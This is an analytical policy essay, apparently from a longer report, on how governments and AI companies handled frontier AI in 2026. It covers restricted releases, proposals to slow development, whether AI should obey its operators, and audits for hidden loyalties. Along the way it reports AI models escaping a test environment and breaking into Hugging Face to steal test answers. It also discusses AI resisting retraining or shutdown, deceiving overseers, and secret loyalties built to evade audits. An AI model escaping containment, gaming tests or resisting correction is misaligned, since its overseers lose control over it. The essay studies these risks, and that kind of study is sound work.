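Anthropic used a staged release for Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level before long, perhaps including some who would be less careful. The independent software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude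 Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction as a way to give the industry time to prepare.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations to the first 50. How many organisations should get access depends on the threat model. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per month (an invented figure) of letting an attacker use its access. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% a month with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. The first 50 maintain the software that most people depend on, so later additions probably bring smaller security gains while the risk keeps rising. Someone worried about power concentration would want a longer list, because they would see each additional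 independent organisation as a check on the company.

The head start lasted about seven months, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model had matched Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, in AISI's hacking tests. Much of the restriction's value therefore depends on how many repairs had reached users' machines by the time the weights were public.

On the same day as the expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing before release. The final order creates a voluntary process. The NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", which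 officials help to choose. The order sets no waiting period before public release and does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that storing sensitive details about models in government systems gives attackers a new target. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies give them. He also wants the tests to cover biological weapons and automated AI research.

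Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June, after officials learned of the Amazon report, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those working at Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

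In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it examined the bypass and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the single piece of attack code in the report. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can try to repeat the comparison. If the findings are right, the bypass added almost no risk. The directive was also poorly suited to preventing misuse in general, since American criminals would have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality.

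The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Its filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work with Anthropic as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests, which is a much broader standard than resistance to hackers.

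OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was next. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the US government's first request to restrict an American model before its launch. A source said officials had intervened because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published the next day, said the company had complied and had told the government which partners would take part in the preview. OpenAI objected to making this process the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. The company released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Sam Altman spoke of "many changes" after talks with officials and called the officials' technical capabilities "impressive". The delay may therefore have improved the product.

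Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished its voluntary framework in August but still had not published it in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that big companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and it was still unclear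 which models it covered.

### The Stimson Center's criticism

In late June, the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argued that restrictions like these concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while doing little about weak software. The think tank expected open models to match Mythos within a year, and Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have done so in about seven months. It wants governments to use the time to repair software, yet the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the agency that defends civilian government networks. It also suspects that officials could use safety reviews to punish companies they dislike, since the restrictions followed a public clash over the military use of Anthropic's models.

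Its case is strong against a permanent system of restricted access but weaker against the original restriction on Mythos Preview, because the partners used the delay for the kind of repair work the Stimson Center recommends. It concedes that temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos".

| Step in 2026 | Fast takeoff | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
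| Mythos Preview restricted, 7 April | Little effect: Anthropic could still use it for research | Better: repairs began before attackers had an equal model | Worse: one company chose who got it | Unclear: slower adoption, but big firms gained first |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Slightly better: officials see some models earlier | Better: coordinates testing and repairs | Unclear: checks companies but strengthens officials | Little effect |
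| Fable 5 suspended, 12 June to 1 July | Slightly better: showed that officials can stop a model quickly | Little effect: weaker models could do the same | Worse: officials acted without a published standard | Little lasting effect |
| GPT-5.6 delayed, 26 June to 9 July | Little effect: tests focused on security | Slightly better: more time to test safeguards | Worse: officials influenced who got access | Little effect |

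The restriction on Mythos Preview is the easiest of the four to justify, because its security benefit was large and the concentration of power it caused could have been temporary. That concentration grows the longer a company or an agency chooses who gets the strongest tools. In October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing list with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. This opens the programme to many more people, though Anthropic still sets the conditions. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. Published criteria and a fixed end date for each restriction would further reduce the concentration of power while preserving the head start.

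Controls on release do least against fast takeoff, because the most dangerous model may be one that nobody plans to release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI had never intended to release the research model, so a rule about public access would not have covered it. Joe O'Brien, Rosen's co-author, expects companies to keep more of their best models unreleased, partly to avoid misuse and partly to speed up their own AI research. He wants the NSA to test powerful internal models whether or not the company plans to release them.

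## Should frontier development be slowed?

A company can keep a finished model from the public and still use it to build the next one, so people who fear a fast takeoff often want to slow development itself. They propose at least four different policies.

A pause stops the training of more capable models. The most popular version goes further and would prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed an open letter demanding this.

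A speed limit lets development continue but restricts how quickly AI can improve AI. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. In 2024 a group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or another without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. A waiting period is easier to check than meaningful approval. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

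In a unilateral slowdown, one firm or country slows development while the others continue. Anthropic, for example, is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Under the last proposal, governments and companies would build the means to slow frontier development later, such as inspection methods and agreed danger thresholds, without slowing it now.

### What the extra time would do

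Under fast takeoff, the time gained by slowing development would go to alignment research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

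One objection to a pause is that chips and ideas accumulate during it. Suppose developers stop training better models for a year, but the stock of chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. The first developer to resume then has six times the effective computing power it had before. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level through several intermediate models, and testers could have learned from each. In this extreme case, the pause delays only the models that would have appeared during that year. A dangerous model that was two years away still arrives in two years, but after a larger jump from the model before it.

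In practice, a pause would probably build up a smaller stock of unused chips and ideas than the objection assumes. Companies that can't sell better models have less reason to buy chips, and if AI systems do much of the research, stopping them also slows the flow of ideas. But the objection is a good reason to prefer a speed limit to a pause followed by unrestricted development, because intermediate models would keep appearing under a speed limit.

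Slowing down also helps against misuse, especially in biology, where defence takes years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that AI can more easily supply the knowledge that biological attackers lack than the factories and respirator stockpiles that defenders need. Slowing down helps less in software. IFP estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. Halving that pace would give a hospital ten months to prepare for each doubling, but it wouldn't affect models that attackers have already downloaded.

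Whether a slowdown helps against gradual disempowerment depends on how developers use the chips they free up from research. IFP would move them to safety work and to spreading existing AI more quickly through the economy. That makes a slowdown cheaper and more popular, but it also speeds up the replacement of workers. Schools, tax systems and labour laws get more time to adapt only if adoption slows or holds steady, so some versions of the policy don't help.

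Power concentration is the hardest case. To enforce a pause, somebody must be able to enter a data centre, find out what the chips are doing and order the work stopped. An official with that power could use it against a company he dislikes. Anyone exempt from the pause would also gain, and the military and intelligence agencies are the most likely to be exempt. If they continued frontier development while companies paused, the state would have exclusive access to the most advanced AI, which would make a coup easier.

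But automated research inside a single company also concentrates power, because the company's internal models can pull far ahead of everyone else's. A speed limit on internal use would narrow this gap. Amodei also wants companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as supervisors at some banks work alongside the staff. These evaluators would be more likely to notice a secret loyalty than auditors without that access.

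### Slowing down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing even though both would gain if both held back. In an invented example of how this affects safety, a careful company A and a careless company B compete for a prize worth 100, and an AI takeover would leave both with nothing. If both race or both slow down, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90% chance. With a 20% risk of takeover when both race, each company's expected payoff is 0.8 × 50, or 40.

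| | Risk of takeover | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 40 | 40 |
| Only A slows | 24% | 8 | 68 |
| Only B slows | 16% | 76 | 8 |
| Both slow | 10% | 45 | 45 |

If A slows down alone, the risk rises from 20% to 24%, because B, the careless company, will probably win. If both slow down, the risk falls to 10%. A slowdown by B alone would help, but careless companies are the least likely to slow down voluntarily.

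Companies A and B would both be better off if both slowed down, but a promise alone won't be enough. A would gain about 31 by breaking its promise while B kept its own, and B would gain about 23 by breaking its promise while A kept its own. A penalty of 35 would deter both if inspectors caught every breach. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

A country that slows down alone may do better than a company that does so, because the country's rivals partly depend on its technology. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add another seven. If that is right, Chinese developers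 would lose much of their speed when American developers slowed down. They would still close part of the gap first, and it is uncertain how much further they could go without a leader to copy.

### Buying a lead to spend on safety

A country that is eight months ahead can spend six months on testing and still be first. IFP therefore wants the United States to extend its lead. It thinks tighter chip controls and measures against distillation could, in the best case, increase that lead to more than two years. So someone who wants AI to develop slowly may have reason to help one side go faster.

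The argument works much better for slowing the rival than for speeding up the leader. Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and China in 32. The time for safety work runs out when China reaches that level. If the United States speeds up and arrives in 16 months, its lead doubles to 16 months, but the deadline is still month 32 at best, and earlier if China copies the new models or races harder. The United States gains only more time to study an advanced model, which has some value if Amodei is right about the bacteria but also means living with a dangerous model for longer. Restricting China's access to chips could move the deadline to, say, month 36.

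A lead also helps only if the leader uses it to slow down. The leader must know roughly how far ahead it is, protect its model weights from theft, and stop domestic rivals from overtaking whichever company pauses. It must also still want to be careful when the time comes, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Anthropic's 14 days equal about 6% of an eight-month lead, and its six-week delay equals about 17%. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. President Trump treats the American lead as something to keep.

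*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) applies a similar argument to companies. Amodei thinks the leading company has the most influence over everyone else's safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's practices are inadequate. The trade-off would look better if a law specified in advance which test results oblige the leader to slow down, because the decision would then depend less on what the company prefers at the time.

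### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argues that the world may need more time, that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools to slow everyone down do not exist yet.

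A GitHub user saved the list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later passed 1,300. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the company's view that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

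The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. It also sets no threshold or date and does not commit the signatories' employers to anything. This vagueness probably helped it attract so many senior signatories, who may disagree about when to use the tools.

Amodei went further on 12 September. He had concluded that AI was now speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had alarmed him. He warned that a more capable swarm of AI agents, if equally misaligned, might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan begins with evaluators inside each company, followed by limits agreed among democratic countries and then an agreement with authoritarian ones. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that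 Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

### The government's response and the critics

Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bessent's point is a serious objection to a long American halt, but the July statement calls for an international effort because nobody wants to stop alone.

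On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Basu reports that it calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Amodei called it "a start". The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits the speed of development. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order for a self-regulatory body that might have gone further.

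State politicians have been more receptive. In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately establish a mutually agreed pacing framework.

Those who want a halt think these measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants required by law would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he hopes for. The real delay would be shorter, since the previous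 model could continue the research during each wait.

Other critics question who would control a slowdown. David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the leading firms from newcomers, and said that a company worried about its models can slow down without anyone's permission. A company can, but slowing alone may not make anyone safer, as the payoff example shows. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Karpf's criticism is harder to answer, and the White House accord leaves the companies largely policing themselves.

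China also has reason for suspicion. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". Amodei and IFP both want to cooperate with Beijing on safety while tightening chip controls against it. Those controls may give Washington something to bargain with, but Beijing could reasonably conclude that a joint slowdown would keep it in second place.

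### Is it safer to build only the capacity?

IFP makes 23 recommendations for preparing to slow frontier development without slowing it yet. They include giving CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and building a data centre to show that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. IFP also wants companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, and it wants Congress to protect whistleblowers.

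Measures that help outsiders see what is happening look good or harmless under all four threat models. They give warning of a takeoff and of new dangerous abilities, and make it harder to hide a plot. They do little about gradual disempowerment but don't make it worse. A pause, however, can turn from helpful to harmful if rivals continue, chips pile up or the enforcer abuses its power.

A government with the power to forbid research and shut down any data centre can use that power for reasons unrelated to safety, even if it acquired it only as a precaution. IFP recognises this danger and says that no measure should create a regulator likely to be misused. But its own package would expand the intelligence agencies' monitoring of foreign AI and widen the American lead, and someone who fears an American power grab would not consider that neutral. A power to forbid research would be safer if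 it also covered government laboratories, required a court's approval and expired unless the legislature renewed it.

Preparation may also take too long. In September, Amodei warned that the world had 6 to 12 months, and the technology for verifying an agreement with China still needs prototypes. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may already make domestic enforcement feasible. Someone who expects a takeoff within a year should therefore prefer a domestic speed limit now to a programme that only builds capacity, even at some risk to the American lead.

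## Should AI systems obey whoever controls them?

Slowing development would give researchers more time to align AI systems, but someone would still have to decide whose wishes a system should follow. A developer can train a system to obey its operator (whoever gives it instructions), to follow the developer's rules even when the operator objects, to serve the operator only within the law, or to act on its own values.

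Commercial chatbots obey users within rules set by the developer. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be as helpful as possible. When a tester played the part of an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, and named them. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse such requests, which made it follow OpenAI's wishes over the user's. Guest and colleagues point out that this protects against misuse by users but not by the developer. They call the remaining danger the "bad principal problem", where a principal is whoever an AI system serves.

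### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue for a trade-off from three premises: misaligned AI is dangerous, aligned AI is a stronger tool for a bad operator, and many current alignment techniques make AI both less likely to take over and easier to misuse.

People usually think misaligned AI is dangerous because power helps with almost any goal. One objection is that a moderate amount of power is often enough, and that trying to take over the world has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure" always benefits from more resources. Another objection is that AI may act on many habits learned for particular situations rather than consistently pursue a single goal. They reply that training keeps the habits that work,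 which may include seeking power. They claim only that the premise is credible, which seems fair because both replies are informal.

The premise about bad operators is easier to accept. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't reliably do its part. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the stronger claim, made by some philosophers, that aligned AI enables misuse by definition because it does whatever its operators want. A system aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would not ignore any of those people's interests. Whether alignment increases misuse in practice therefore depends on the alignment techniques used.

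The most common techniques train models on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model, and constitutional AI replaces most of the human judges with a language model. Developers use these methods to teach a model to refuse some requests as well as to be helpful, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can use the same methods to teach it to comply instead.

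Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. For instance, researchers find the pattern that corresponds to honesty and strengthen it, but they could also weaken it to make the model more deceptive. This requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer or someone who has stolen the model can do it to a closed model.

Research on robustness looks better. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, which makes jailbreaks harder without giving anyone a new way to choose the model's goals. But a robust system with badly chosen goals would be harder to redirect.

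Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that alignment need not do so in principle. Alignment comes in degrees, and some forms may prevent an AI takeover without making a system useful to a dictator. One option is to give systems limited goals that they can finish. Another is static alignment, in which a system's goals match its operator's today but do not change when the operator's do. That would hinder a plotter who needs years of cooperation, though it could also leave the system misaligned once circumstances change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few techniques and call the matter "necessarily speculative". They also say that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always makes misuse easier, because it could reduce the risk of takeover by more than it raises the risk of misuse.

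### Obedience under the four threat models

In a fast takeoff, obedience is good because people can stop, correct and retrain an obedient system. If the threat is misuse, refusals are better because an obedient system also helps attackers. But every refusal that a developer trains into a model also lets the developer limit what its users can do.

Whether obedience to the operator raises or lowers the risk of power concentration depends on who is trying to seize power. A system that obeys its operator is useful to a plotting president who has deployed it in the army. A system that puts the developer's rules first could resist that president, but it would be useful to a plotting chief executive who controls those rules.

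Concern about gradual disempowerment seems to favour obedience, since people keep more influence if machines do as they ask. But a system that always agrees with its user can make the user more dependent, because they stop hearing objections and get out of the habit of checking. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, examine the obvious remedy of training models to push back. A developer could give a model better access to established facts, or teach it to decline when a user wants help with a pseudoscientific theory. This might reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment, but people worried about that same risk could object that it lets AI systems and their developers override users' commitments, which concentrates power. A misaligned model with better access to facts may also learn more about its own situation, which would help it deceive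 its overseers.

Some of this conflict disappears if models disagree without refusing. A model can tell a user that his theory is wrong and then help him write it up, which leaves the decision with him. Models could refuse only requests that endanger other people. Even so, a company whose model argues with hundreds of millions of people has a lot of influence over what they believe.

### An unlawful order

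*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an American president is losing her re-election campaign in 2032. The armed forces use teams of AI agents for cyber operations, and an AI adviser can pass the president's orders directly to them. She secretly orders one team to assassinate her opponent.

Three kinds of system would respond differently to this order and to others she might give:

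| Order | Fully obedient | Refuses unlawful orders | Acts on its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill an election rival | Obeys | Refuses | Refuses, if its values are good |
| Seize ballot boxes under a new emergency decree | Obeys | Depends on whether the decree is valid, and who decides | Depends on its view of the decree |
| Carry out a lawful attack that it judges wrong | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses |
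| Shut down for retraining | Obeys | Obeys | May resist |

A fully obedient AI system removes a check that exists today. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. Much of the deterrent against criminal orders therefore now falls on subordinates, who can go to prison for carrying them out, while an AI agent cannot be imprisoned.

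A system with its own judgement might save the rival's life, but the same independence could lead it to defy a good president. Suppose there is a 3% chance over ten years that a president gives an order like this and an obedient system carries it out. Suppose also a 5% chance that a system trained to use its own judgement has values bad enough to make it seize power. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the obedient system is safer. If the 5% were 1%, the independent system would be safer. These figures are invented, and the comparison favours obedience by assuming that training for it always works. Still, researchers generally expect obedience to be easier to achieve than good values. Errors in an AI's values are also more dangerous than errors in one officer's, because thousands of copies would share them.

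The system that refuses unlawful orders looks best, since it would refuse an order to commit murder but would let people switch it off. It will sometimes be wrong about the law, though. If it wrongly refused one lawful order in a thousand, an army that gave it 10,000 lawful orders a day would have ten of them refused. The damage would be smaller if the system passed doubtful cases quickly to a human lawyer.

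A harder problem is that the president could respond to a refusal by ordering engineers to retrain the system. If the system accepts any retraining, it may carry out the murder a week later. If it resists, it behaves like the misaligned systems that people worried about AI takeover most fear. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out more generally that a system people can correct is also one they can repurpose. Training alone cannot solve this, but the law could separate the power to command military AI from the power to retrain it, for example by requiring a court's consent for changes to its legal limits. The system could then accept every authorised correction without the president being able to have it retrained to obey any order.

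### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, to obey a broad set of laws, including core constitutional and criminal law. The agents would otherwise remain loyal to their principals. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the ordinary law of agency, under which someone who acts for another person has an independent duty to obey the law.

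The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its principal. It would be less likely than a human accomplice to betray its principal in a plea bargain, its owner could erase its memory, and it might hide its crimes even from its principal so that he could deny knowing about them. Suing the government may not help the victims. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, but an AI warden is not a "person" he can sue, and in a state with strong legal immunity he may have no remedy.

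Law also has more legitimacy than a developer's values, because voters can at least change it through their representatives. In 2024 Google's Gemini depicted German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse, and many people concluded that technology companies were building their politics into AI.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why the source of the limits matters. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that judges in Washington upheld the decision two to one in September. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had struck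 down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on safety. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has since asked the Washington court to reconsider.

A company's ability to refuse military uses of its AI will reassure people who fear government abuse, but those who fear company power will ask why a private firm should decide how an elected government's army operates. A law-following model would settle part of this dispute by leaving lawful uses to the government. But what counts as lawful can change. Policy Gradients, a publication on AI policy, notes that current policy requires a human in the loop for military AI, and governments can rewrite their policies.

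Laws written for people may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could find workable substitutes for intent, but they accept that current alignment techniques give no strong guarantee that an agent will obey the law. The idea of law-following AI is still new, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it only "plausibly desirable".

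The deeper objection is that whoever writes the rules an AI follows holds the power. A developer can change its own rules quickly, but changing a statute takes a legislature, and courts can strike the statute down, so a plotter needs many more accomplices. AI that follows the law is therefore a good defence against a sudden coup in a country whose courts and legislature still work, but a poor one against an elected leader who captures those institutions over ten years and then gives only lawful orders. It also does little about gradual disempowerment, in which every step may be legal.

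### Published rules and audits for secret loyalties

Many developers describe how their models should behave in a document often called a model spec. Forethought recommends that these documents require AI systems to follow the law, and require systems that do AI research to refuse to build secret loyalties into AI systems. It also wants governments to ensure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. This last rule is particularly useful because it limits the damage even if the systems obey every order.

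Publishing a model's spec lets people outside the company contest its rules. If the spec told the model to favour its developer's chief executive, customers could leave and legislators could object. Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that such pressure may deal with open loyalties but cannot deal with hidden ones, which need technical work.

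Researchers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models in ways that escape black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. Kwon and colleagues also cite a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model in public use can give one person's opinions special weight, though it does not prove that anyone planned a coup.

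Some secret loyalties are harder to find than others. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how a loyalty may wait for a narrow trigger or operate all the time, and may lead to one fixed action or to whatever the model thinks will help. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could test a model for months without activating the loyalty. A model that decides for itself when to act could behave well whenever it suspects a test.

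Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench to find out which audits work. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that it does not reveal when asked directly. Auditors can practise on these models because the hidden behaviours are known. Success would be weaker evidence that auditors could detect a loyalty planted by a company with better AI than theirs. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model.

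Who does the auditing also matters. Policy Gradients warns that a secretly loyal model could overlook intelligence that incriminates the person it favours, and argues that the executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that favours its developer. The executive has much less reason to look for one that favours the president. Auditors who report to the legislature or the courts would be more likely to look for both kinds.

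## Which policies help under every threat model?

A policy is robust if its expected effect is good, or at least not bad, under every threat model, so someone who can't decide between the threat models can still support it. People with very different fears can support audits for hidden loyalties, for example, because the same inspection might also expose a model with goals of its own.

One can test whether a policy is robust by naming its benefit under fast takeoff, misuse, power concentration and gradual disempowerment, then looking for the strongest way it could backfire. A backfire that better drafting would prevent doesn't disqualify a policy, but if the policy needs very good drafting, a legislature may struggle to provide it.

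### Transparency, incidents and whistleblowers

A transparency law could require AI companies to publish their test results, their safety plans and the share of their research that AI now does. These reports would give warning of a takeoff, make a plot harder to hide and show hospitals and software makers which attacks to prepare for.

Company safety plans reveal little about gradual disempowerment, so reporting would have to cover the organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how complex new laws are, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

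Transparency backfires mainly by informing rivals. If a company reports that AI has tripled the speed of its research, its competitors learn that the approach works. Leaving out the methods helps, but sometimes knowing the result is enough to help a rival. When Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they gave organisations a reason to switch to newer encryption, but also encouraged foreign codebreakers to start looking for them. Disclosure was probably still right, since the two companies had found weaknesses separately and others were likely to do so too.

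Incident reports cover what companies learn when something goes wrong. Leicht points to a common model for them, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and can demand evidence but can't regulate airlines. A similar body for AI could spot early signs of misalignment, new methods of attack, and abuse of a model by its own developer. It could also study failures in offices that had handed too much work to AI.

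Investigation should be separate from punishment because the companies that look hardest for incidents will find the most. If every report led to a fine, a careful company would pay more than a careless one, so the law should punish concealment instead.

Incidents can also become a pretext for seizing power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect a large AI-enabled attack to bring dramatic centralisation, and cite Robert Higgs's argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* that governments tend to keep the powers they gain in a crisis. So it matters who investigates them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two outside research groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on the job of evaluating what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people would have felt much worse about an intelligence agency doing it.

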